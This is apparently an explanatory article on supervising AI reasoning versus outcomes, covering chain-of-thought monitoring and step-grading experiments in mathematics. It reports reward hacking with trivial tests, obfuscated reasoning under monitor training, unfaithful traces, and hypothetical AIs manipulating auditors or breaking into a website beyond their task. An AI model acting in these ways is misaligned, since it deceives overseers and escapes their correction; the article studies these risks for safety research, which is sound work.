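# Supervising an AI's Reasoning Rather Than Its Results, and the Risk That It Learns to Hide That Reasoning

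## What does it mean to supervise process rather than outcomes?

Process-based supervision means training or judging an AI system by the steps it takes, without relying on how things turn out. Outcome-based supervision uses the final results instead. A teacher supervises process by marking a student's working rather than the final answer.

AI safety researchers took up the distinction because a system scored only on its results has an incentive to reach them by any method that works, including methods its developers would reject if they understood them. Supervising the method seems like a remedy. The question became more practical after leading developers began, in 2024, to release language models that write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, which supervisors can read. This also created a new risk, that a model scored on how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning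 that looks good but means little.

### Reward, reward hacking and reasoning models

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Training normally counts later rewards too. If an action brings reward r₀ now and leads to rewards r₁, r₂ and so on at later steps, training pushes the system towards the action with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A program that plays Go can therefore learn to give up stones now for a win many moves later. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so training no longer favours actions for the later rewards they lead to.

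Reward hacking is earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. It happens because what designers measure differs from what they want. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind described a simple case in which a model first writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code and is rewarded if the code passes those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model often learns to write only a trivial test, such as one checking that an empty list gives zero, and then a useless program that passes by returning zero for every input.

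A reasoning model is a language model trained to write text for itself before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the reasoning trace. Earlier chat models produced something similar when a user asked them to think step by step, but they wrote it for the user, under the same rules of conduct as any other reply. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the newer training as, in effect, a search for the chains of thought that most help the model reach a high-reward final answer. In this training, the reward depends on the answer, and the chain of thought is not graded.

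### Ought's spectrum

The vocabulary of process and outcome owes much to Ought, a research organisation that in 2022 was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. Ought placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At the outcome-based end, developers train a system end to end, adjusting every internal part to raise a single overall score. At the process-based end, developers break a task into pieces that a person can understand, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly.

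Ought's example of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. MuZero has three networks. The first turns the board into an internal representation, the second predicts how that representation changes after a move, and the third estimates how good a position is and which moves to consider. Training tunes all three jointly for expected reward, so they may not be as separately meaningful as they look. The apparent model of the world, for example, need not represent the game in a way that a person would recognise.

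Ought illustrated the other end of the spectrum with a literature review. Suppose someone wants to know whether an iron supplement will help or harm them. They might start by clarifying what kind of iron they mean, what benefits they hope for, and what would settle the question. Next, they search for papers and check whether each study addresses their question in a population similar to them, is a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has a tolerable risk of bias. They discard any study that fails a check and synthesise the rest. If no study passes, they relax the question and search again.

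Ought conceded that this is far from a great process. But the reader of such a review trusts its answer because each step was sound, and does not have to wait years to see what the tablets did. Each step is also short enough for a person to demonstrate or judge, so developers can train a model on the steps one at a time. An outcome-based alternative would train a single network to answer health questions by scoring its answers, which requires somebody to already know which answers were right.

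The business adviser could be built in several ways. In the outcome-based version, developers train a MuZero-style network on trades, product launches and hiring decisions, and score it by business returns, so it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. In the process-based version, a human supervisor with AI tools thoroughly evaluates possible actions before anyone takes them, and the system learns to imitate the ones that look good in foresight. Ought also described a mixture, in which the system imitates decisions that people chose in advance but uses an opaque predictor of long-term metrics to pick among several that look about equally good. Ought expected most real systems to end up as such mixtures.

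The spectrum predates reasoning models and does not carry over neatly to them. Ought's process-based literature reviewer is made of components, each trained for a job that a person assigned it. A chain of thought is text from one large network, and training on final answers has shaped that text. A trace might work through the iron question under exactly the headings above even if the underlying computation did not follow those steps. Ought's caution about MuZero's parts therefore also applies to the paragraphs of a trace.

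### Three practices under one name

People who talk of supervising an AI's process may have any of three practices in mind: step grading, advance approval or monitoring.

Step grading assigns a reward to each step of a model's written reasoning during training. In the standard example, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI rewarded each correct step in a mathematical solution instead of rewarding only a correct final answer. OpenAI considered it a safety benefit that the method directly trains the model to produce reasoning that people endorse. Training on these grades makes the model write more of whatever the graders liked.

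Grading steps doesn't necessarily exclude outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers who score individual steps often still train on those scores with ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits earlier steps for later rewards. The model then learns a process that both looks good and leads to a high final reward, so a step can be rewarded for what it makes possible later. Under the definition at the start of this section, this is a hybrid of process and outcome supervision.

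In advance approval, the system proposes an action, and an overseer scores how useful it looks before seeing any consequences. Training uses that score and never the later results. In the formula above, developers set γ to 0 and add the overseer's forecast to the immediate reward, so any foresight the system acquires comes from the overseer's judgement. Ought's process-based business adviser is an example of advance approval, whereas its literature review is closer to step grading, which may be one reason readers have interpreted the same essay differently.

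Advance approval can work without anyone reading the AI's chain of thought. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes an AI that brainstorms unseen for five hours and then proposes to send a certain email. This still counts as process-based supervision as the writer Holden Karnofsky used the term, provided that the AI had no internet access or human contact during those hours. Byrnes had at first mistakenly assumed that the proposal depended on limiting unseen computation, though he thinks that may be a fair reading of Ought's version. Both versions trace back largely to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

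A monitor is a person or model that reads a system's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour. It may block an action or call in a human reviewer, but its verdict does not affect the reward, so this kind of supervision judges the system without training it. OpenAI's 2025 account of monitoring depends on this separation, describing the chain of thought as a private space where training does not punish the model for what it writes.

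Much of the disagreement over supervising an AI's reasoning comes from confusing monitoring with step grading. OpenAI's publications show how easily people can confuse the two. In 2023 the company recommended rewarding reasoning that people approve of, but in 2025 it put its hopes in reasoning that nobody has rewarded for winning approval. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) summarises a finding from between those dates, that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can produce obfuscated reasoning, meaning text that looks harmless while the computation behind it serves another purpose. Someone who takes "supervise the reasoning" to mean step grading will see this as evidence against the whole idea, while someone who takes it to mean monitoring will see a reason to keep monitoring but leave the monitor's verdicts out of training.

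A developer can easily slide from monitoring reasoning to grading it. For example, it might monitor reasoning traces for months, find something alarming, and start subtracting reward whenever the same monitor raises a flag. Grading is one form of optimization pressure on reasoning, which is any training signal that makes some reasoning texts more likely than others, whether intended or not. Rewarding final answers also exerts some of this pressure, because it favours the traces that lead to good answers. So even "ungraded" reasoning, which no one scores directly, is never free of all pressure.

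### Faithfulness, monitorability and load-bearing reasoning

Whether a trace is worth reading depends on two properties that are often conflated, faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as faithful only if its content is present in the network's internal activity and contributes causally to the output. No one can check that from the text alone, so researchers test it indirectly. Some add a cue to the question that influences the answer and check whether the trace acknowledges it, while others alter the trace and check whether the answer changes (*Learning to Be Monitored*, 2026).

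Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a system's behaviour from what it can observe. OpenAI stresses that it depends on both the monitor and the model. A more capable monitor raises it, and a model whose reasoning is harder to follow lowers it. Li and colleagues found a case where the monitor was the weak point. They asked a jury of three language models to grade another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code, and gave the jury the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On cases held back for testing, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have matched 53% of the time. In one case the jury accepted a claim about a memory overflow that two human reviewers rejected as technically wrong. The task was hard and the test set had only 59 cases, so the result is weak evidence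 about monitors in general, but it does show that a monitor can misjudge an analysis even when it has the trace and a reference answer.

Conversely, a trace can be useful to a monitor without being complete, or even honest. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a toy example of a model with a mathematics problem too hard for it and a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model tries the problem and fails. It then writes that in a dream it saw it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, which is 16. After some more work on the original problem, it wonders what 16 plus 7 is and answers 23. The model invented the dream and never mentions the clue, so the trace fails a strict standard of faithfulness that requires the model to acknowledge the clue.

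A monitor could still learn a good deal from the trace. It shows all the arithmetic that leads to 23, and that arithmetic has no visible connection to the problem the model was meant to solve, so the answer evidently came from somewhere else. The trace meets METR's relaxed standard, which requires only that the text show every major step *or* acknowledge the clue. A trace that attributes 23 to divine inspiration and shows no working fails both standards.

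METR suggests thinking of the chain of thought more as a scratchpad the model uses when a task demands it than as a narrative of what happened inside the model. This leads to the idea of load-bearing reasoning, which is written reasoning the model needs to complete the task. To estimate whether a clue required such reasoning, METR asked models to solve many variations of it without writing any. METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less, and as trivial if the probability was 99% or more. Li and colleagues credit Emmons and colleagues with a similar distinction between a chain of thought that is part of the computation and one that rationalises a conclusion.

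When reasoning is load-bearing, a model can't reach the answer without writing the steps down in some form. It can use a trivial clue without writing it down, so the clue's absence from the trace is unsurprising. A capable model can probably work out 7 + 8 × 2 without writing anything down, so the dream trace shows that written steps are useful, not that they are necessary. METR acknowledges that a reader may not understand even load-bearing steps. Much then depends on controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its reasoning when told to. A highly controllable model might write out all the necessary steps in wording that no monitor would recognise.

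## Why would supervising reasoning make an AI system safer?

Ought set out the case for supervising process in 2022 under the label "safety by construction". Ought said the essay contained almost no new ideas. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can't specify long-term objectives such as "don't cause side effects that we would dislike if we understood them". They train on proxies instead, which measure whether things seem good.
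2. As systems become more capable, they find the easiest way to score well on a proxy. If the easiest way is to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution, a system trained on outcomes will eventually do that.
3. If people understand the role of every component, and have good reasons to expect each component to fill its role, the system has less room to behave in this way.
4. A system supervised by process is therefore safer than a similar system supervised by outcomes.

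Ought was more cautious in its wording than in its label, saying only that developers "may be able to avoid this failure mode" if they understand the components.

The claim about gaming applies only where cheating is easier than doing the job. In 2022 Ought thought AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics, but Lindner's example of the trivial test shows that gaming takes little skill when the cheat is easy.

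One commenter on the forum copy of the essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* favoured another remedy, which was to make the outcome measure harder to cheat. The commenter thought that someone who knows which outcome a machine-learning system was optimised for, and in which environment, could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of hand-written code. Automated searches for inputs that break the system would probably be easier too. If so, developers might do better to spend their limited human supervision on specifying the outcome. This objection is reasonable for tasks where real use resembles training. It is weaker in unfamiliar conditions because, as another commenter noted, a system optimised only for a metric may not behave as desired there.

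### Why understood parts might help

Ought's claim about components rests on an analogy with engineering. Engineers and astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it consisted of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan. Programmers trust an algorithm after reasoning about what each function does and how the functions fit together. Ought also counts a component as understood if it was built and understood by something that people already understand. People would then not have to inspect every part themselves, and trust could extend to systems too large for any one person to check.

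The analogy is weaker inside the components. Ought acknowledged that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since training sets the values in every layer to whatever makes the whole network work well. People may therefore know what a component is for without knowing how it works.

Ought proposed limiting black-box computation, which nobody can follow, and uninterpretable intermediate state, which is information the system carries from one stage to the next in a form nobody can read. A system that knows a few facts its developers don't is less dangerous than one that has, in effect, developed whole branches of science they can't follow. Limiting both makes a system less likely to hide knowledge on that scale. Ought expected this to help at the margin, alongside interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity means.

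How much supervising reasoning helps depends on how long the system works between inspections. Byrnes compared two cases in an exchange with Karnofsky, partly reproduced in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*. The language model GPT-3 runs through 96 layers of computation and then outputs a token (a word or part of a word) that a person can read and judge. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a task on its own, might work for three days before its user checks whether there is more money in the bank. Byrnes considered short cycles safer. Karnofsky agreed that the interval matters but considered it separate from whether training rewards processes or outcomes.

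Short cycles may also make a system less useful. In his 2023 post, later retitled *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes wrote that if developers allowed only a little unseen computation at each step, he would stop worrying about a sudden betrayal but would doubt that the AI could do much useful work. Ought was betting that small, comprehensible steps can add up to difficult work.

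### Tasks whose outcomes arrive too late

Ought also had a practical reason to supervise process. Many important tasks have no outcomes to train on. Its examples included predicting the long-term effects of vaccines, AI policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research. Collecting outcome data for them ranges from expensive to impossible. It is much easier to collect data on whether people keep watching videos, whether a short conversation persuades someone, or what will happen in the next 30 minutes.

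If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback. Ought saw this as a problem because people will need help with policy and safety research, where feedback is slower, while AI is advancing rapidly. It gave new toxic molecules as an example of what quick feedback makes easier to develop.

Process supervision can work around the missing data if developers can break a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, as in Ought's literature review. Ought called breaking tasks down this way the fundamental problem in building a process-based system. It expected that the designer could divide the task, or that the system could do so as it worked, since people can supervise that step too.

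Ought expected the practical and safety arguments to merge in the long run. If developers only know how to train on outcomes, they will either be unable to use AI for most of the tasks they care about or have very effective systems pursuing flawed objectives.

Process supervision still depends on somebody recognising good reasoning, which is its weak point. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that alignment research is easier to evaluate when people can check it by experiment or by formal methods. It presents this kind of research as the most promising to automate, and suggests that it could then help automate what the essay calls conceptual alignment research. But experimental results are outcomes, and where they are unavailable, a supervisor has only the argument to judge and has had little chance to learn which arguments turn out to be right. Process supervision therefore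 makes it possible to train on these tasks, but the supervisors' judgment limits how good that training can be.

### What approval can miss

A supervisor's approval is also a proxy, since it measures whether a step seems good. An AI system can therefore game process supervision too, and anyone who argues that process supervision is safer has to show that gaming it would do less harm than gaming supervision based on results.

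Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, gives a reason why rewarding an AI for plans approved in advance might be safer than rewarding it for outcomes. An AI rewarded for real-world results could raise its score by interfering with anything that affects those results, whereas one rewarded for its plans could do so only by influencing the person who reads and approves them. That approval process is much simpler to protect.

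That person can still be persuaded. Byrnes expected a system trained this way to explain its proposed steps clearly at first. The explanations would then gradually become more elaborate and turn into subtle manipulation, and into outright disinformation where the auditors couldn't check. Karnofsky accepted that training would favour steps that look better than they are, but didn't think this was the kind of tendency that leads to an AI escaping control. Byrnes tentatively agreed. Their reasoning is plausible as far as training incentives go, because the system is rewarded for approval and not for what a bad plan later does, so training doesn't push its errors towards any particular harm. A person who acts on a persuasive but mistaken plan may still do serious damage.

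An approved step can also have effects that the supervisor doesn't see. Karnofsky's example was code that appears to work but also corrupts the development environment, making the code seem to perform better than it does. If developers score the code by its measured performance, they reward the corruption. If they score it by reading it beforehand, the inflated performance doesn't affect the reward, but the code still earns approval if the reader misses the corruption. Developers can still watch what happens after an approved step and stop the system if something goes wrong, but using those results as reward would be a return to outcome-based supervision.

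Hidden effects may also occur before the step. Byrnes imagined a company that gives an AI unmonitored internet access and asks it to design a cheaper lidar unit, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The AI breaks into a website to read a paywalled textbook on reducing manufacturing costs, which improves its proposal for a first step. It then proposes listing the existing approaches and estimating their costs. The auditor, unaware of the break-in, gives this sensible step a high grade, which rewards the break-in too. Byrnes saw a continuum from downloading free articles to outright theft, with the same incentive at every point.

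Karnofsky replied that the audit could avoid this. In his version, the auditor asks the AI for several alternative next steps and trains it on which one looks best. Developers could block the AI from using a browser or other tools while it generates those alternatives, so an illegal search during the audit couldn't help it win. Byrnes later described a stricter version of the proposal, in which the AI is isolated whenever it is working out what to do next. In both versions, only part of the safety comes from judging the AI's steps, and the rest comes from restricting what it can do.

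Harmless steps may also add up to a harmful plan. One step might set up an account, another let a program spend from it, and a third schedule the program to run unattended. A supervisor could reasonably approve each step without asking what they do together. Both the modules and the deployment plan of Ought's telescope were well understood, so the analogy holds only if somebody also checks how the steps combine. That becomes harder if the system divides up its own tasks, because then perhaps nobody looks at the whole plan.

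When a supervisor approves each step in advance, training doesn't reward a step for what it makes possible later, so it gives the system no reason to spread a scheme across several steps. This removes one cause of harmful combinations of steps, though steps can still combine badly by accident.

### Aims that training never rewarded

Byrnes's most serious safety objection is about what happens inside a step. In his post's account of the lidar project, the AI does some thinking that nobody sees, then prints that step 1 is to list the technical approaches and what their parts cost. It does more unseen thinking, then prints that step 1.1 is to search the papers and patents and sort them into categories. It continues like this, and people occasionally audit a printout.

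Each printout of an AI's reasoning is the outcome of unseen thinking before it, even though the printouts look like a process to anyone who reads only them. For this reason, Byrnes called the name "process-based" almost a shell game. He complained that the term blurs developers' plan to grade the printouts with their hope that the printouts describe everything important that is going on.

Grading the printouts also shapes the AI's unseen thinking, because better thinking leads to better printouts. Byrnes argued that grading would reward the AI for planning ahead, setting subgoals, inventing strategies and predicting how an auditor will react. These are most of the abilities an AI would need to use a printout as the first step in a plan of its own.

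Whether the AI would have such a plan depends on what aims it acquires. Byrnes was worried about goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns an aim that fits its training but leads to unintended behavior in new situations. An auditor grades a step partly by what she expects it to lead to, so an AI that predicts the future well will also predict its grades well. It may come to prefer some futures over others. During training, those preferences would usually lead to steps that auditors like, so the grades would strengthen them. In some unfamiliar situation, the AI may prefer an action that auditors would grade poorly. A capable AI might then do something irreversible the first time this happens, before a low grade could correct it.

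Karnofsky claimed less for process supervision than this objection assumes. He hoped only that if developers don't reward unintended behaviour, they might not get it, even when the AI has room for it. Byrnes agreed that the proposal addresses one real problem. An AI may happen to seek a little money or influence in a way that helps with its task, and developers may unknowingly reward this, which teaches the AI to do it more often and more skilfully. An AI graded only on proposals, and isolated while it prepares them, avoids that cycle.

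The two disagreed about how much danger would then remain. Karnofsky thought goal misgeneralization was noticeably less likely to cause a problem than rewarding the pursuit of unintended outcomes, while Byrnes thought misgeneralization was still a massive problem. They differed largely because they expected developers to build powerful AI in different ways. Byrnes said he would mostly share Karnofsky's optimism about a system trained almost entirely to imitate human writing, because it would plan only in ways typical of people. But he credited that safety to the imitation rather than to process supervision, and he expected reinforcement learning to be central to powerful systems. He warned that his conclusions might not apply to language models. Reasoning models match neither case exactly, because developers train them first on human text and then by reinforcement learning.

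Byrnes is also criticizing Karnofsky's version of the idea, which permits long stretches of unseen thinking. Ought's limits on black-box computation are meant to prevent the kind of extended private planning that Byrnes described, but they may make the system less capable.

### Does end-to-end training usually win?

Ought conceded that you could "almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. When developers tune a system made of meaningful components this way, its score improves, but soon nobody can interpret the components separately.

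Even a small change in training can move a system from supervised reasoning towards supervised results. Ought described a question-answering system that begins with separate networks for writing search queries, extracting passages and summarising them, each trained on human examples or feedback. Developers then let the query writer learn whichever queries lead to highly rated final answers, instead of imitating human ones. Ought gave OpenAI's WebGPT as an example of this design.

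Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems, which were later replaced by end-to-end systems. Ought said that nobody knew how to make the structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks, and called this "the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". It added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers preferred outcome-based methods even where those methods worked worse.

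Byrnes thought Karnofsky's version would make powerful systems much less capable, perhaps so much that they could achieve nothing significant. Safety researchers call the capability that developers give up to use a safer method an alignment tax. Byrnes gave three reasons for expecting a large one, all of which arise because the system aims only to make its next proposal look good in an audit.

The auditor lacks the context to judge the AI's proposals. Suppose an AI is designing an aircraft and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The question may be excellent, but she can't tell without a deep understanding of the design so far. Because the AI has no stake in the aircraft, she must use her grades to distinguish the useful proposal from perhaps a million similar ones, rather than just confirm that the question is reasonable. In the worst case,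 she would have to redo much of the project.

The auditor also can't see what the AI already knows. Byrnes imagined an AI that says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The AI might be unsure, or it might already know the rule and have learned that auditors like such proposals. Training would then favour purchases that look informative to the auditor, which may not give the AI the information it needs.

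Finally, requiring approval rules out good actions that people don't understand. In a match against a human champion, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which experts would not have recommended. An AI that must justify every step in advance couldn't act on insights like that unless it could explain them. A supervisor may want this restriction for dangerous actions, but it still means losing some good ones. Long audits with help from other AI systems would reduce this loss, though Byrnes didn't expect them to eliminate it.

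These are thought experiments. Byrnes said that in 2023 the tax might be zero or even negative, because the AI systems of the time were poor at working things out and learning from mistakes. He also worried that there were good counter-arguments he hadn't looked hard enough to find. Measuring the tax would take experiments, and it probably varies by task, since a supervisor can follow a school-level proof much more easily than an aircraft design.

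### Two attractors

Ought responded to the competitiveness problem by arguing that process-based design might sustain itself once established. It called both process-based and outcome-based systems attractors, meaning that a design tends to stay in place once people have adopted it. Outcome-based systems are attractors because any developer can improve a metric by training end to end, and the resulting system is hard to take apart.

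A process-based system might resist that change by reviewing it like any other proposal. For example, one component proposes adjusting some of the system's internal values because tests show that this improves overall results, and it has to explain its reasoning. Another component weighs the costs and benefits, finds that the change would leave some parts without a clear role of their own, and rejects it.

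Ought admitted that this attractor looked much narrower than the outcome-based one. The story applies only to individual systems, and it assumes a fairly clear line between components that have a role of their own and components that don't. A commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* saw a more basic gap. An evaluator that enforced such a rule would protect the system, but its maintainers would have to add the rule while under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome.

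The commenter suggested that economics might protect modular systems better. Someone building a robotic arm could train a single network to turn camera images directly into movements, or join a general-purpose vision network to a general-purpose action network through a shared description of objects. The modular design is likely to be much cheaper, because many customers share the cost of training each part. This argument holds only while training costs more than running the finished system. Sharing costs also favours reusable parts, whether or not people can understand them. The commenter was unsure whether a large model that others adapt to their own uses has the safety profile of a process-based system or an outcome-based one.

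Events since 2022 have mostly gone the way Ought feared. Reasoning models are single large networks whose main reinforcement learning rewards final answers, and developers adopted that training because it worked. Ought's fallback argument was that process supervision doesn't have to be adopted everywhere. If early advanced systems cause trouble, people may switch to process-based methods for the most important uses, provided someone has already worked out how. Norms or laws could also encourage the switch. This position is more modest and more credible, but it depends on people noticing the trouble, and Ought worried most about gaming that supervisors don't notice.

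### Is the supervised reasoning doing the work?

Every version of the argument that relies on reading an AI's reasoning also assumes that the reasoning people supervise is the reasoning that produces the result. The design of Ought's question-answering system gives this assumption some support. Developers train the network that summarises separately from the network that writes queries, and the summariser receives only the text that earlier stages pass to it. A poor extract from those stages makes the summary worse. An inspector who reads the extract has read most of what the summariser had to work with, apart from what it learned in training.

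A chain of thought lacks this separation because the same network writes the steps and the answer, and it can still use the original question and its own internal activity when it answers. If the network reaches the answer in a way it didn't write down, a supervisor can approve every step while the computation behind the answer remains as unsupervised as it would be under outcome-based training. Nothing in this setup guarantees that the answer depends on the written steps, so researchers have to test whether it does for each model and task.

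## What happened when reasoning steps were graded in mathematics?

Mathematics is well suited to testing process supervision because a program can check the final answer and a person can check each step. Researchers can therefore count how often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which would be much harder with a business plan.

### How a step grader works

Developers train a reward model, usually a language model itself, to score another model's work. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution ends in the right answer, while a process reward model estimates whether each step is correct.

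To build a process reward model, developers have a language model write many solutions, with one step per line. People or programs label each step as correct or incorrect, and the developers train the reward model to predict those labels from the problem and the steps so far. An outcome reward model needs much less labelling, because a program can compare each final answer with an answer key and give the whole solution a single label.

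Suppose a pen costs £3, and a customer buys four and pays with a £20 note. How much change is due? A model writes:

1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = £14.
2. The change is 20 − 14 = £8.

Both lines are wrong, but the errors cancel and £8 is the right answer. The final answer matches the answer key, so an outcome reward model learns from this solution as a good example. A person labelling the steps would mark the first line as a mistake. A process reward model trained on such labels might estimate the probability that each line is correct as 0.05 and 0.10, which multiply to 0.005. A sound solution might get 0.98 and 0.97, or about 0.95 overall.

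Developers can use these scores to rank solutions. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. This leaves the model unchanged.

They can also use the scores as reward in reinforcement learning, which does change the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one formula, in which the reward for step t is log qₜ, where qₜ is the reward model's probability that the step is correct. Over a whole solution the rewards add up to log(q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T), which is highest when the reward model gives every step a high probability of being correct. But the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so this formula on its own gives no positive reward for progress. A model could score almost perfectly by writing one trivially correct sentence and stopping.

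### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first detailed comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, testing a DeepMind language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. Checking answers against an answer key does not detect trace errors.

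Their most outcome-based method started from a model that had seen only five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the ones with the right answer, then repeated the cycle. In their most process-based method, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

The researchers also trained both kinds of reward model. For the process reward model, annotators compared the model's solutions with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, which gave labels for 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions. At test time the model again wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose among them by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

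| How the model was trained | How a solution was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| To imitate human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| To imitate human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
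| To imitate human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then process reward model scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on right answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating people did, and it needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. But the reasoning behind those answers was worse. One example, chosen to be unflattering, asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote the nonsensical statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and doubled the six to get the right answer, 12.

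The trace figures are noisy because annotators checked only 200 problems per model and often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both annotators saw it, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The range for imitation is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap. The same pattern appears when an outcome reward model chooses the solutions, which makes the pattern more believable.

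More strangely, the outcome reward model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time but final-answer labels only 77% of the time, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer to check it. An outcome reward model might therefore reject the pen solution above, even though its answer matches the answer key, because errors rarely cancel and bad steps mostly led to bad answers in the training data. They warned that this may not hold outside mathematics.

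### Let's Verify Step by Step

OpenAI's 2023 recommendation of process supervision came from a much larger experiment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built reward models from GPT-4 and tested them on MATH, a collection of competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, marking each step positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly gave the labellers solutions that the current process reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so these labels were more useful for training it than labels on solutions with obvious errors.

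For the main test, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The process reward model's top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

This comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, and the outcome reward model had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, even when the large model also supplied the outcome labels, which meant it could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. The advantage therefore came partly from showing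 where mistakes were, and not only from rejecting such solutions.

Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final answers, which the later study attributes to scale. Its data suggest that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels, but that step labels do better once there are enough of them. The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, where it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

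Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. This is evidence against the large tax that Byrnes expected, but only for conditions that favour the supervisor. Byrnes's auditor struggled to judge a step without knowing the whole project, whereas the people labelling MATH solutions could see the whole problem and were given the correct final answer.

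The experiment also left out what matters most for training, because the researchers never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the reward model's scores. Their results show that step scores are good for picking a solution from a large set. Searching through 1,860 solutions gives a reward model's mistakes some chance to show, but the model writing the solutions had no opportunity to learn what the reward model would wrongly accept. Uesato and colleagues did train on step scores, and the last two rows of the table show no benefit over training on an outcome reward model's scores.

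### Why DeepSeek turned away from step grading

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes a reasoning model trained without step labels. The reward for an early version, R1-Zero, came from simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

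R1-Zero also scored 95.9% on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had used, without a reward model to choose among 1,860 attempts. This showed that developers no longer needed step labels to get strong mathematical reasoning, which weakened the commercial case for paying people to write them. It doesn't show that outcome rewards work better than step rewards, because DeepSeek started from a much stronger model. Its ordinary chat model, built on the same base, already scored 90.2%.

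DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people don't scale.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the work.

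The last reason applies equally to outcome reward models, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks. It objected to using a learned model as the judge when a rule could check the answer. It still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, as Lightman and colleagues had, but thought the gains too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. DeepSeek also cautioned that its failure didn't prove the approach couldn't work.

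DeepSeek did grade some of R1's reasoning. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, so when DeepSeek trained R1, the finished model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. A separate safety reward model scored R1's entire response to some prompts, including the reasoning.

### Step graders in 2025 and 2026

Research on step graders continued after R1, partly because a reward for the final answer is still the same whether the model reasoned well or got lucky. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies models that answer hard science questions by guessing a result and checking that it fits, without deriving it. The paper conjectures that final-answer rewards encourage this, since a correct guess gets as much reward as a derivation, and suggests penalising guess-and-check during training. It doesn't test either idea in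 a controlled training experiment.

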